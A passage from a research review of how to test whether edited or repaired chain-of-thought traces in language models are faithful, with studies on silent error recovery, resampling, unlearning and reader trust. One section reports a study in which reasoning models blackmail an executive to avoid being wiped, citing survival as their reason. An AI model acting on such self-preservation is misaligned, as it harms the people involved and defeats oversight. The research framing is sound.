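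Lewis-Lim and colleagues also inserted cues, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and examined cases where the cue changed the answer. In some distilled models, traces that never acknowledged the cue still raised the model's confidence in the cued answer step by step. The written steps influenced the answer but didn't reveal why the model favoured it. So even if a test showed that the £2 depended on the £6, the trace might still omit a more important influence on the answer.

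The difficulty of the question matters too. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a trace that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. They sorted the continuations into silent bypass, where the model continued correctly without mentioning the error; self-correction, where it pointed out the error; and error propagation, where it reached a wrong answer. The table gives the results from 21,238 Gemma-2-9B continuations.

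| Questions | Model's usual accuracy (%) | Silent bypass (%) | Self-correction (%) | Error propagation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The kinds of error differed between the datasets, so Jia and Mu ran further tests to separate the effect of the error from that of the question. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. When they put verbal errors into the GSM8K traces instead, 6.5% led to wrong answers. The difficulty of the question mattered much more than the kind of error.

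The division between silent bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. A language model classified the cases, and rewording its instructions changed the share of bypasses among the correct continuations from 4.0% to 89.2%. The rate of error propagation did not depend on that wording.

The pens problem is about as easy as GSM8K problems get, so cancelling errors are an unlikely explanation for it, given these results. The results give little evidence about whether the model made a slip in writing or had settled the answer in advance, since either could look like a silent bypass.

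Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, without adding errors to the traces. At successive points in a trace, they tried to predict the final answer with a probe, by making the model answer early, and by having another model read the text so far. On MMLU questions, the probe and the early answer predicted the final answer long before the other model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, very closely for DeepSeek-R1 but less so for GPT-OSS. The researchers conclude that both models did more of their real reasoning in the text when the questions were hard.

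One possible reason is that a model can recall the answers to easy questions. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking four small models the same questions in eight languages, replacing one word of the trace with its opposite, and measuring how far the probability of the original answer moved. On factual questions, the change affected 4% of answers in English but 35% in Yoruba, for which the models had far less training text. Questions that needed calculation or logic showed no such clear trend, as one would expect if the model has to work those out in any language. The models often failed to give a usable response in Yoruba, which makes that comparison less certain.

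In a post about the true-thinking score, Zhao and colleagues argue that the many decorative steps they found in traces for hard competition problems count against the idea that difficulty makes reasoning more faithful. But the findings are compatible, because an answer may depend heavily on a few crucial steps in its trace even if most of the others contribute nothing.

### Silent recovery

The pens trace looks like a silent recovery, in which a model reaches the right answer despite an error that its trace never mentions. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced such cases in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They took correct, valid traces for maths word problems from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, changed a number that was essential to the answer, and had the model continue. They checked by hand that carrying the error through would have given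 a wrong answer, so a right answer meant the model had recovered. They called a recovery faithful if the continuation identified the error, and unfaithful if it did not mention it.

All three models recovered more often when the error was large (adding 101 to a number) than when it was small (adding 1). GPT-4 pointed out more of the large errors and silently recovered from fewer, while Claude and Llama silently recovered much more often. The last experiment tested only GPT-4, which recovered most often from numbers miscopied from earlier text, less often from new miscalculations, and least often from miscalculations that the trace repeated. The position of the error affected recoveries in which GPT-4 pointed out the error much more than it affected silent ones. Yee and colleagues infer that the two kinds of recovery use different mechanisms.

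Recovery from a miscopied number is easy to explain, because the model can look back at the original. The £6 is a new miscalculation, so the model would have had to calculate the £8 itself or get the £2 some other way.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that silent recovery could be very common after an inserted error. They put a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K problems, the models ended their reasoning with a wrong result but gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases. The models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. In one case, the reasoning ended with $20, but the model correctly answered $18.

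Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorized the answers or were ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. The models still recovered on new, unpublished problems, and also when the researchers hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models detected the error internally. If so, correcting the written number would often bring the text closer to the model's computation, as it would if the model had only miswritten the number.

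In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used probes of models' internal activity to tell correct traces from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.95. The models expressed almost as much confidence in the incorrect traces as in the correct ones. Four attempts to use the probes' signal to correct the errors all failed, so a model's internal activity can apparently indicate an error without helping the model fix it.

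### Errors that nobody inserted

Silent recovery is much rarer when the error is the model's own. In ordinary GSM8K traces, Phan and colleagues found a wrong conclusion followed by a right answer in 1.9% of cases for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.5% for the two larger ones. Even among the smallest model's traces with wrong conclusions, only about one in nine had a right answer. When these models made mistakes, they usually followed them to a wrong answer.

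Arcuschin and colleagues looked for naturally occurring cases by having five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each answer more than 20,000 mathematics and physics problems once. Another model checked every step of the correct responses for errors that later steps silently fixed. It flagged at most 0.12% of correct responses on GSM8K and at most 2.14% on the other two problem sets.

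Some of the flagged errors were trivial. In a problem about bananas, GPT-4o wrote y = 2 × y instead of y = 2 × 70, then used 140. In a better example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out when a film star should leave home for a premiere. It wrote that she must leave 9 minutes before another guest arrived, then recalculated the figure as 21 minutes without comment and used that to get the right answer. Changing the 9 to 21 would do little harm because this trace, unlike the one about pens, has later lines that show where the answer came from.

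Arcuschin and colleagues classed their search as a negative result because they found silent recoveries only where there was probably contamination, meaning that the models had seen the problems and answers in training. Their direct evidence of contamination was slight and consisted mainly of two models reciting problems from a different competition. Contaminated cases are still relevant to repairs. If a model remembers that the answer is £2 but writes £6 in an intermediate step, correcting the multiplication makes it look as though the model calculated an answer that it had actually recalled.

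Most natural errors in traces with right answers are easier to explain than this. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports 24 such traces out of 237. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model openly repaired it. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven, it was a numerical or algebraic slip too small to affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which identifies the premises of each step, found that only 14.4% of erroneous steps led to wrong final answers. Another 6.0% served as premises for correct answers, and most of the rest were not used to reach any conclusion.

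An editor should therefore check whether anything later in the trace uses the flawed step. If nothing does, correcting it will seldom hide how the model reached its answer. If the answer seems to depend on the flawed step, as £2 seems to depend on £6, the text cannot show how the model actually reached it. The editor would have to test the model before claiming that the correction describes what it did.

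## What tests on an edited trace can show

An obvious way to test a repair is to give the model the repaired trace and have it answer again. This shows how the model responds to the repaired trace. If the model answers £2 when given "4 × £2 = £8", the result doesn't show that the corrected step explains the original answer, because the model reached that answer with £6 in its input.

The editor can learn more by running the model many times on both versions. Suppose the model continues each trace from just after the multiplication, and answers £2 in 50 of 100 runs with the mistaken £6 but in 99 of 100 with the corrected £8. These results would show that the error made £2 less likely, so the number had some influence on the answer. They wouldn't explain how the model reached £2 despite the £6 in the run whose trace the editor corrected.

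### What a regenerated answer could mean

A regenerated answer is ambiguous even as evidence about the repaired trace. For each result on the pens problem, the table gives some possible explanations and an extra test that would help to distinguish them.

| Answer after the repair | Possible explanation | Extra test |
|---|---|---|
| £2 | The model used the £8 | Change £8 to £9 and see whether the answer becomes £1 |
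| £2 | The model copied the £2 from the trace's last line | Remove the last line |
| £2 | The model could answer from the question alone | Ask the question without a trace |
| £2 | The model ignored the repair and did new reasoning after the trace | Make the model answer immediately |
| Another amount | The correction changed the calculation, or the new wording disturbed the model | Reword the original trace but keep its £6 |

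No single test can show whether a reasoning trace is faithful. A model that still answers £2 after the trace is edited to read £9 may not have used that number, or it may have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

Copying a stated answer is a serious problem with small models. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, put errors into the last third of worked solutions to school maths problems and had Qwen 2.5-3B read them and answer. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line and kept all the reasoning. Most of the apparent importance of the last steps came from the answer line. On 60 synthetic problems whose solutions didn't restate the answer at the end, it was errors in the first third that lowered accuracy, by 77 points.

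Garcia also gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. Larger models did so much less often. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, repeated it in 30% of cases, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 did so in about 1%.

When these models wrote their own solutions, Garcia found that the answer was fixed early in fewer than 5% of cases, so the models were not simply disregarding reasoning. A model may therefore work through the steps when it writes a trace but take the answer from the last line when given a finished one. The repaired pens trace ends with "The change is £2", so an editor should cut the trace off after the multiplication before asking the model for a new answer.

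Garcia recommends asking the model the question without any trace before drawing conclusions from an edited one. If the model does just as well without the trace, an unchanged answer doesn't show whether it used the edited step. Most current models can probably solve the pens problem without a trace, so an unchanged answer there would not be informative.

Reasoning models often write a further explanation between the trace and the answer, which also complicates these tests. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) altered the conclusions of traces and compared the answers six models gave immediately with those they gave after explaining themselves. While explaining, the models often added reasoning and departed from the conclusion in the trace. A regenerated answer may therefore depend on new steps the editor has never seen.

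The phrasing of a correction may also matter. Xiong and colleagues inserted steps that misstated the options of a multiple-choice question, for example by moving each option to the next letter. They counted a model as faithful if it adopted the new letters and changed its conclusion to match, or if it explicitly rejected the step and kept its conclusion. On graduate-level science questions, QwQ-32B met this standard in 40% of cases when the step read like ordinary forward reasoning, and in 69% when it read like the model going back to check. An editor who changes £6 to £8 without comment gives the model no sign that the step was rechecked. "Wait, 4 × £2 is £8" might have more effect on the answer, although it would make the explanation less polished.

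### Text the model would not have written

An edit can also fail to change an answer because the new text doesn't fit the model's own reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if it would not have. They argue that a single trace is too little evidence of what a step does, because the model could have continued from the same point in many ways. They instead use resampling, in which they cut a trace just before a sentence, let the model continue many times, and compare the outcomes with those of continuations that keep the sentence.

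They measure a sentence's importance with:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of outcomes with sentence Sᵢ in place. The other distribution covers continuations in which the model wrote a sentence Tᵢ with a different meaning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

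Suppose half the continuations answer £2 and half answer £4 when the faulty multiplication is in place, but 90% answer £2 when the model writes something else there. The importance of the faulty line is then 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.37. The method would need some adjustment for the pens problem. Macar and colleagues judge difference in meaning by comparing numerical representations of whole sentences, and two sentences that differ by one digit would probably be too similar to count as different.

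In their main test case, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. The researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled each sentence 100 times. Some traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like an explanation for the blackmail. A model often repeats an idea after someone removes it, so the researchers separately examined only the continuations in which the idea never came back. In those, removing the statements about survival made almost no difference, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model planned what to do mattered more.

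So the sentence that best explains an action to a reader may have little to do with why the model took it. An editor who improved the passage about survival would be changing a part of the trace that has hardly any effect on the decision.

Macar and colleagues then inserted sentences that might deter a model from blackmail or, in a related scenario, from exposing the executive. For example, some expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. The off-policy versions, which were handwritten or came from another model or from the same model in a different context, had effects clustered near zero. The on-policy versions, which the researchers selected from the model's own continuations at that point, had larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets.

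In the blackmail scenario, models ignored 11.4% of on-policy insertions and 24.5% to 27.6% of off-policy ones. One model had just written that only the executive could start the wipe. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model went straight on to the details of his keycard.

If an editor improves a step in a reasoning trace by hand and the model still gives the same decision, that is only weak evidence that the original step didn't matter. The model may have ignored the new text because it didn't fit the rest of the trace.

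Models may be less likely to ignore repairs to arithmetic than other handwritten edits. On competition maths problems, they ignored only 9.2% of handwritten insertions, compared with 32.3% of on-policy ones, and the handwritten ones changed the direction of the reasoning more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Changing £6 to £8 may even count as on-policy, unlike adding a page of smooth prose in the editor's own style, because most models would be more likely to write £8 there than £6.

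Rewriting can make text improbable under a model's own distribution even when the content stays the same. A pilot for *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) used a procedure in which a model accepts or rejects proposed text token by token, according to its own probabilities. The model rejected the first token of all 335 long-winded rewrites, even those it had produced itself under a different instruction. An editor therefore can't assume that a rewrite is on-policy just because the same model wrote it, although a rejected first token doesn't show that the rest of the rewrite was improbable.

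Resampling can also reveal influences that no single correction would remove. Macar and colleagues collected traces in which a hint had led a model to a wrong answer without the trace mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and gave the same model longer and longer portions of each trace. The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. They call this biased reasoning and think "post-hoc rationalization" is often too strong a term for it. If a bias is spread across a trace, an editor who corrects only the one visibly wrong line will leave most of the bias in place.

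### Why the inserted reasoning has to disagree

A researcher can test whether reasoning affects an answer by inserting an argument for a different answer. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) is a benchmark that uses this method. Its 7,186 items come from seven areas, including maths, code, law and paper reviewing, and each pairs a problem with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote the arguments, and GPT-5 screened them. The researchers place the argument at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue.

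They define an output's stance as the answer that its text supports, and test two properties. An output has stance consistency if its reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same answer, or if the text identifies a reason for changing course. The inserted argument has causal influence if it changes the stance of either the model's reasoning or its answer. With o for the original output and o′ for the output after the insertion:

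RF(o, o′) = χ(o) × χ(o′) × κ(o, o′)

Here χ is 1 for a consistent output and 0 otherwise, and κ is 1 if the argument had causal influence and 0 otherwise. An output passes only if all three values are 1. Across twelve open models, 49.7% of tested outputs failed. The most common reason was that the output departed from the inserted argument with no explanation of what was wrong with it.

On the pens problem, the inserted text might give the price of a pack as £1.50, so that four packs cost £6 and the change is £4. A model passes the test if it follows this text and answers £4, even though that answer is wrong, and fails if it answers £2 without comment.

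Han and colleagues use an item only if the inserted argument opposes the answer that the model's own reasoning supported, which was true of about 73% of items. If both support the same answer, an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model followed the argument or ignored it, and a changed answer probably has an unrelated cause. An answer-fixed repair always supports the original answer, so an editor who wanted to use this test would need another version of the trace that argues for a different answer.

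The consistency measure would not distinguish the two pens traces either. Han and colleagues treat the whole trace as one block and extract the answer it supports. The original and repaired traces both conclude that the change is £2, and the final answer after each is £2, so both count as consistent even though the original contains an incorrect subtraction.

Under their definition of causal influence, a model can fail even when it explains why it rejects an argument. Suppose it reads the argument for £4, points out that a pack costs £2, and returns to £2. Neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed stance, so κ is 0. Xiong and colleagues would count the same behaviour as faithful. The 49.7% figure therefore depends on a debatable definition, although Han and colleagues found that lack of causal influence was a less common cause of failure than inconsistency.

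Pass rates also varied widely, from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B, and were much lower in maths (28.1%) than in legal decisions (70.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that a model must fix an error to finish a maths problem, and often does so silently, while a legal question leaves room for several defensible arguments. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, they found no significant relationship between accuracy and passing.

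The researchers tested only open models in the main study because several commercial providers don't let users edit a trace. When they pasted the argument into a conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had said.

### A control for the editing

If an editor rewrites a whole paragraph to correct one number, either the new number or the new wording could change the model's answer. A control edit would change the wording but keep the calculations. In the pens example, it might read "Each pack holds 3 pens, so Mia needs 4 packs. At £2 a pack, they cost £6." If the answer changes as much after this edit as after the correction, the editor has no evidence that the correction mattered.

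Wang and Reid found a way to make such rewrites on a large scale, although they wanted to know whether longer traces improve accuracy. They turned the arithmetic in a trace into a graph, with a point for each calculation, such as 12 + 8 = 20, and links to the calculations that depend on it. Two traces matched if they contained the same calculations with the same values, linked in the same way. The researchers then had models write concise and long-winded versions of each trace, and checked that these matched the original.

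They tested four models on eight sets of problems. The longer versions usually led to slightly more accurate answers, typically by 1 to 4 percentage points. This gives an editor a rough idea of how much wording alone can change a model's accuracy. If a repair adds a paragraph of explanation and raises accuracy by 2 points, the correction itself may have contributed nothing. The effect of wording was sometimes much larger, as on a letter-joining task where the longer versions raised one model's accuracy by 27.6 points.

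Checking that two traces contain the same reasoning proved difficult. Wang and Reid used a statistical classifier based partly on the graphs, and a language model as a judge. The classifier tended to reject longer versions while the judge tended to accept them, and the estimated benefit of length was three to four times larger with the classifier. An editor who relies on one automatic check to confirm that a control preserves the original reasoning could therefore be misled.

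To prevent copying, the researchers hid the numbers in a rewrite before the model completed it. In a separate analysis, they found that 60% to 80% of rewrites contained the correct answer as a number. For the pens problem, removing the last line would be enough, whereas hiding every number would also hide the £8 that the editor wanted to test.

Wang and Reid also compared traces without rewriting them. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same question and paired a short trace with a longer one that followed the same plan. For 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer traces were 0.5 points less accurate on average, which is practically no difference. An editor could search a model's own samples in the same way for a pens trace that follows the same plan but gets £8. The model would have written that trace before its answer, but in a different run, so the trace would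 not explain the £2 that the editor started with.

### Testing the tests

All these methods assume that a model's response to altered text reveals something about faithfulness. To check this assumption, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava made such explanations in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) by changing what a model treats as fact.

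Zaman and Srivastava create two altered versions of one model that give the same answer for different reasons. In the first version, Rihanna is a researcher, and in the second she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" should then be faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score. They call the share of pairs where this happens the test's causal diagnosticity, which would be 0.50 with guessing.

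They ran four tasks on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The table summarizes the eight results for each test they applied to reasoning traces.

| Test | What it does | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the trace short | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the trace with dots | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
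| Paraphrasing | Rewords the trace and expects the same answer | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CC-SHAP | Compares the input words behind the trace with those behind the answer | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

No test was reliably better than guessing. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring significantly above 0.50 in five of its eight results. It also damages the text least. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a sentence cut off in the middle may confuse a model just because it is incomplete. Macar and colleagues found the same problem with off-policy edits.

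The word-insertion test did even worse, scoring 0.000 on every task, and simulatability never exceeded 0.077. These figures overstate the tests' weakness because both, as used here, give coarse scores that often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Early answering's score on Qwen's fact-checking task fell from 0.752 to 0.030 when Zaman and Srivastava made it produce a yes-or-no result instead of measuring the change in probability.

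The known cases are also open to doubt. In the main experiments, the researchers "edited" the models by putting new facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. To see whether an edit had worked, they checked whether the altered model found the supposedly faithful explanation more probable than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did in fact-checking, but less than half the time in a task about analogies between capital cities. Some labels in that task were therefore probably wrong, and the 0.94 in the table comes from that task. The results give good reason to distrust the tests, but they don't support a precise ranking of them.

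Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, designed tasks in which the output shows which intermediate calculations the model must have performed. They labeled each trace by comparing it with those calculations, without editing the models. Their benchmark has 3,066 traces from ten models on 13 tasks. Most of the tests they evaluated performed close to chance, and performance fell on longer traces. The best AUC was 0.70 for judging whole traces and 0.59 for judging single steps, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

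The 0.59 is the more relevant figure for judging whether a particular line describes what the model did. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such labels are tied to the tasks researchers built to obtain them. The tests might do better or worse on ordinary questions. Shen and colleagues, who used human labels instead, compared eleven methods of detecting unfaithful traces and found that detection was harder on questions requiring specialist knowledge and with more advanced models.

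### Changing the model instead of the text

Deleting "4 × £2 = £8" from a trace doesn't remove the model's ability to multiply 4 by 2. Any test that edits only text has this limitation, because the model may supply the missing information from its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the information from the parameters:

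1. The model answers a question directly, and then again after writing a trace. The researchers keep only the questions on which the two answers agree.
2. They split the trace into sentences and take one at a time.
3. They briefly retrain the model to make the main words of that sentence less likely, while keeping its predictions on sentences from other traces much the same.
4. They ask the question again without a trace. If the answer changes, they conclude that the model had relied on the information in the sentence.

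A trace counts as faithful if retraining the model to unlearn any one of its sentences changes the answer. The retrained model answers without a trace, so it can't copy the answer from one or react to unfamiliar wording.

The researchers tested four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 250 questions from each of five datasets. They checked that the retraining had not simply damaged the models. On unrelated questions from the same dataset, between 94.8% and 99.5% of answers stayed the same, and scores on a general exam fell by at most 0.3 points. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the answer changed, averaged over the four models, for this method and for adding mistakes to the text.

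| Dataset | Unlearning a step | Adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 45.8 | 26.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 54.8 | 34.5 |
| Sports (plausibility of statements) | 48.4 | 46.1 |
| StrategyQA (questions needing several facts) | 43.0 | 40.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.9 | 30.0 |

Unlearning changed more answers in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests on edited text may underestimate how faithful traces are. They regard their own figures as a lower limit, since a model might have several ways to reach an answer and still give that answer after losing one.

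But the figures also depend on how thoroughly the researchers made the model unlearn each step. The more they reduced a sentence's probability, the more often answers changed, with a correlation of 0.889. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that traces are generally faithful, but the correlation could partly reflect wider damage to the model that their checks missed. In one of their examples, unlearning a sentence that only stated the answer made that answer less likely. A trace could pass the test because of a sentence like that, even if none of its reasons affected the answer.

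They also ran a study with people that bears on how convincing a step looks. In 100 cases, participants saw a question, the model's answer and its trace with one step highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how well that step supported the answer. The researchers compared these ratings with the drop in the answer's probability after they made the model unlearn the step. The correlation was 0.15, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

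Readers therefore seem to be poor judges of which steps in a trace the model relied on. An editor who strengthens the steps that look most important may not be strengthening the ones the model used. The study is small, though, and participants rated only how well a step supported the answer, not whether they believed the whole explanation.

An editor could in principle use unlearning to compare a flawed step with its correction without showing the model either one. If unlearning "4 × £2 = £8" changed the model's answer about the pens but unlearning "4 × £2 = £6" did not, that would suggest the model had relied on the correct product all along. Tutek and colleagues think procedures are harder to unlearn than facts, so a correction to a factual step, such as the name of a capital city, would be easier to test than a correction to arithmetic. The editor would also need permission and equipment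 to retrain the model, which rules out closed models.

Unlearning and text-editing tests measure related things, but they are not interchangeable. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to write traces that scored well on one test, then measured their scores on the others. Training on one text-editing test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on elementary science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the tests had been unrelated, about 36 in each set would have improved by chance. Training on the unlearning test improved scores on text-based tests more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions.

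A model can therefore become more faithful by one measure without improving by another. Adding mistakes and paraphrasing test for nearly opposite behavior, since a good score requires the answer to change when mistakes are added and stay the same when the trace is paraphrased. An editor who says that a repaired trace has passed a faithfulness test should name the test, because the same trace might fail a different one.

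## Do repaired explanations convince people?

No recent study of language models seems to have shown readers the same trace before and after an answer-fixed repair. The experiment would be simple to run. Half the readers would see the pens trace with £6 and half with £8, and everyone would say whether they believed the £2 answer and how they thought the model had reached it. Researchers would then repeat the experiment with traces that end in wrong answers, since a repair that makes right answers more believable may also make wrong ones more believable.

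Existing studies provide only indirect evidence. Most compare an explanation with no explanation, or an explanation of a right answer with one of a wrong answer.

### Removing an error that readers might notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) made reasoning worse instead of repairing it. They took 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text, from a dataset that labels them acceptable or unacceptable, and had GPT-4V write sound reasoning for each verdict. For some scenarios, they then kept the verdict but removed a key sentence from the reasoning, rewrote one so that it contradicted the rest, or added a detail that was in neither the image nor the text.

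Each of 800 people read one item. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements. In the table, a verdict is right if it matches the dataset's label.

| Verdict | Reasoning | Readers reporting an error (%) | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 4 | 5.86 | 4.45 |
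| Right | Missing step | 31 | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Right | Contradiction | 55 | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Right | Invented detail | 51 | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Wrong | Sound | 27 | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Wrong | Missing step | 48 | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Wrong | Contradiction | 82 | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| Wrong | Invented detail | 78 | 2.07 | 1.43 |

These figures suggest that repairing a contradiction might raise agreement much more when the verdict is right than when it is wrong. Agreement with right verdicts was 1.24 points higher when the reasoning was sound than when it contained a contradiction, while the difference for wrong verdicts was only 0.09. The pens trace has the right answer, but its last line contradicts the one above it, so repairing it might make readers noticeably more willing to accept the £2 answer.

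The comparison is imperfect because the sound and spoiled versions came from different scenarios. People also have their own moral opinions, which probably explains why sound reasoning did so little to convince them of wrong verdicts. Their reports of errors partly reflected those opinions, since 27% found an error in sound reasoning for a wrong verdict.

An editor could keep a wrong answer and leave out the step that would expose it, such as the subtraction in the pens trace that ends in £4. Among readers of wrong verdicts, 82% reported an error when the reasoning contradicted itself, but only 48% did when a step was missing. Replacing a contradiction with a gap might therefore stop many readers from noticing the error.

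Even when the answer is right, repairing the reasoning may make little difference to readers who would have missed the error. Across all the spoiled items, people who reported no error rated their agreement at 4.08 on average, close to the 4.21 for sound reasoning, while people who reported an error averaged 3.30. But Park and colleagues didn't control who noticed the errors, and someone who dislikes a verdict may look harder for a mistake.

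Readers also reported an error more often when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps" (50.4% of cases) than when it used words such as "clearly" and "definitely" (40.5%). Their agreement and trust hardly changed. An editor who removes the hesitation from a trace while correcting it may therefore make any remaining errors harder to spot. Xiao and colleagues removed this kind of hesitation when they rewrote the mental-health training data.

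Studies of factual questions provide similar evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult questions with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

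People accepted the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. An editor who altered the Brazilian figure to fit the answer would remove a contradiction that some readers had taken as a warning. But Kim and colleagues didn't create the contradictions deliberately, so the difference may have come from the three questions involved. None of their explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so they couldn't test whether removing one would help people accept a right answer.

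### Accepting right and wrong answers

Palod and colleagues studied explanations of answers that readers could not easily check. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

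The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw one of the following:

- R1's raw reasoning trace.
- A summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini.
- An explanation supporting the answer, which DeepSeek-V3 wrote afterwards.
- Arguments for and against the answer, also by DeepSeek-V3.

The supporting explanation is the most like a repaired trace of these, because its author started from a fixed answer and wrote the strongest argument for it.

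Palod and colleagues report recall, the percentage of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy, the percentage of all judgements that were correct. The percentage of wrong answers accepted, W, follows from these two. Half of the answers were wrong, and people judged 100 − W per cent of those correctly, so:

accuracy = ½ × [recall + (100 − W)]

W = 100 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For the supporting explanation, W is 100 + 75.0 − 2 × 58.3, or 58.4%. The table's last column gives the percentage of responses that rated the explanation helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer.

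| What people saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) | Rated helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 | – |
| Supporting explanation | 75.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 83.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0 | 55.2 | 60.4 | 56.5 |
| Summary of trace | 64.6 | 52.2 | 56.2 | 64.0 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and supporting explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures support "persuasive" better than "not informative". Compared with seeing only the answer, seeing a supporting explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14.1 points and of wrong answers by 5.1 points. Seeing a trace raised acceptance by 15.1 and 1.9 points, respectively. If the explanations had been purely persuasive, both rates should have risen by similar amounts. People who saw a trace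 were also exactly as accurate as those who saw arguments on both sides. The researchers describe seeing both sides as the only condition that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also calculated "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They state that traces and supporting explanations increased it, but in their results it was highest when people saw only the answer (47.3%), followed by supporting explanations (43.9%) and traces (41.9%). They attribute the high figure for answers alone to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

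In each condition, 25 people judged four right and four wrong answers, giving only about 100 judgements of each kind. Chance could easily produce differences of 5 or 10 points, so the study can't establish that the explanations were informative either. The rise of about 15 points in acceptance of right answers is the strongest evidence that the explanations affected people at all.

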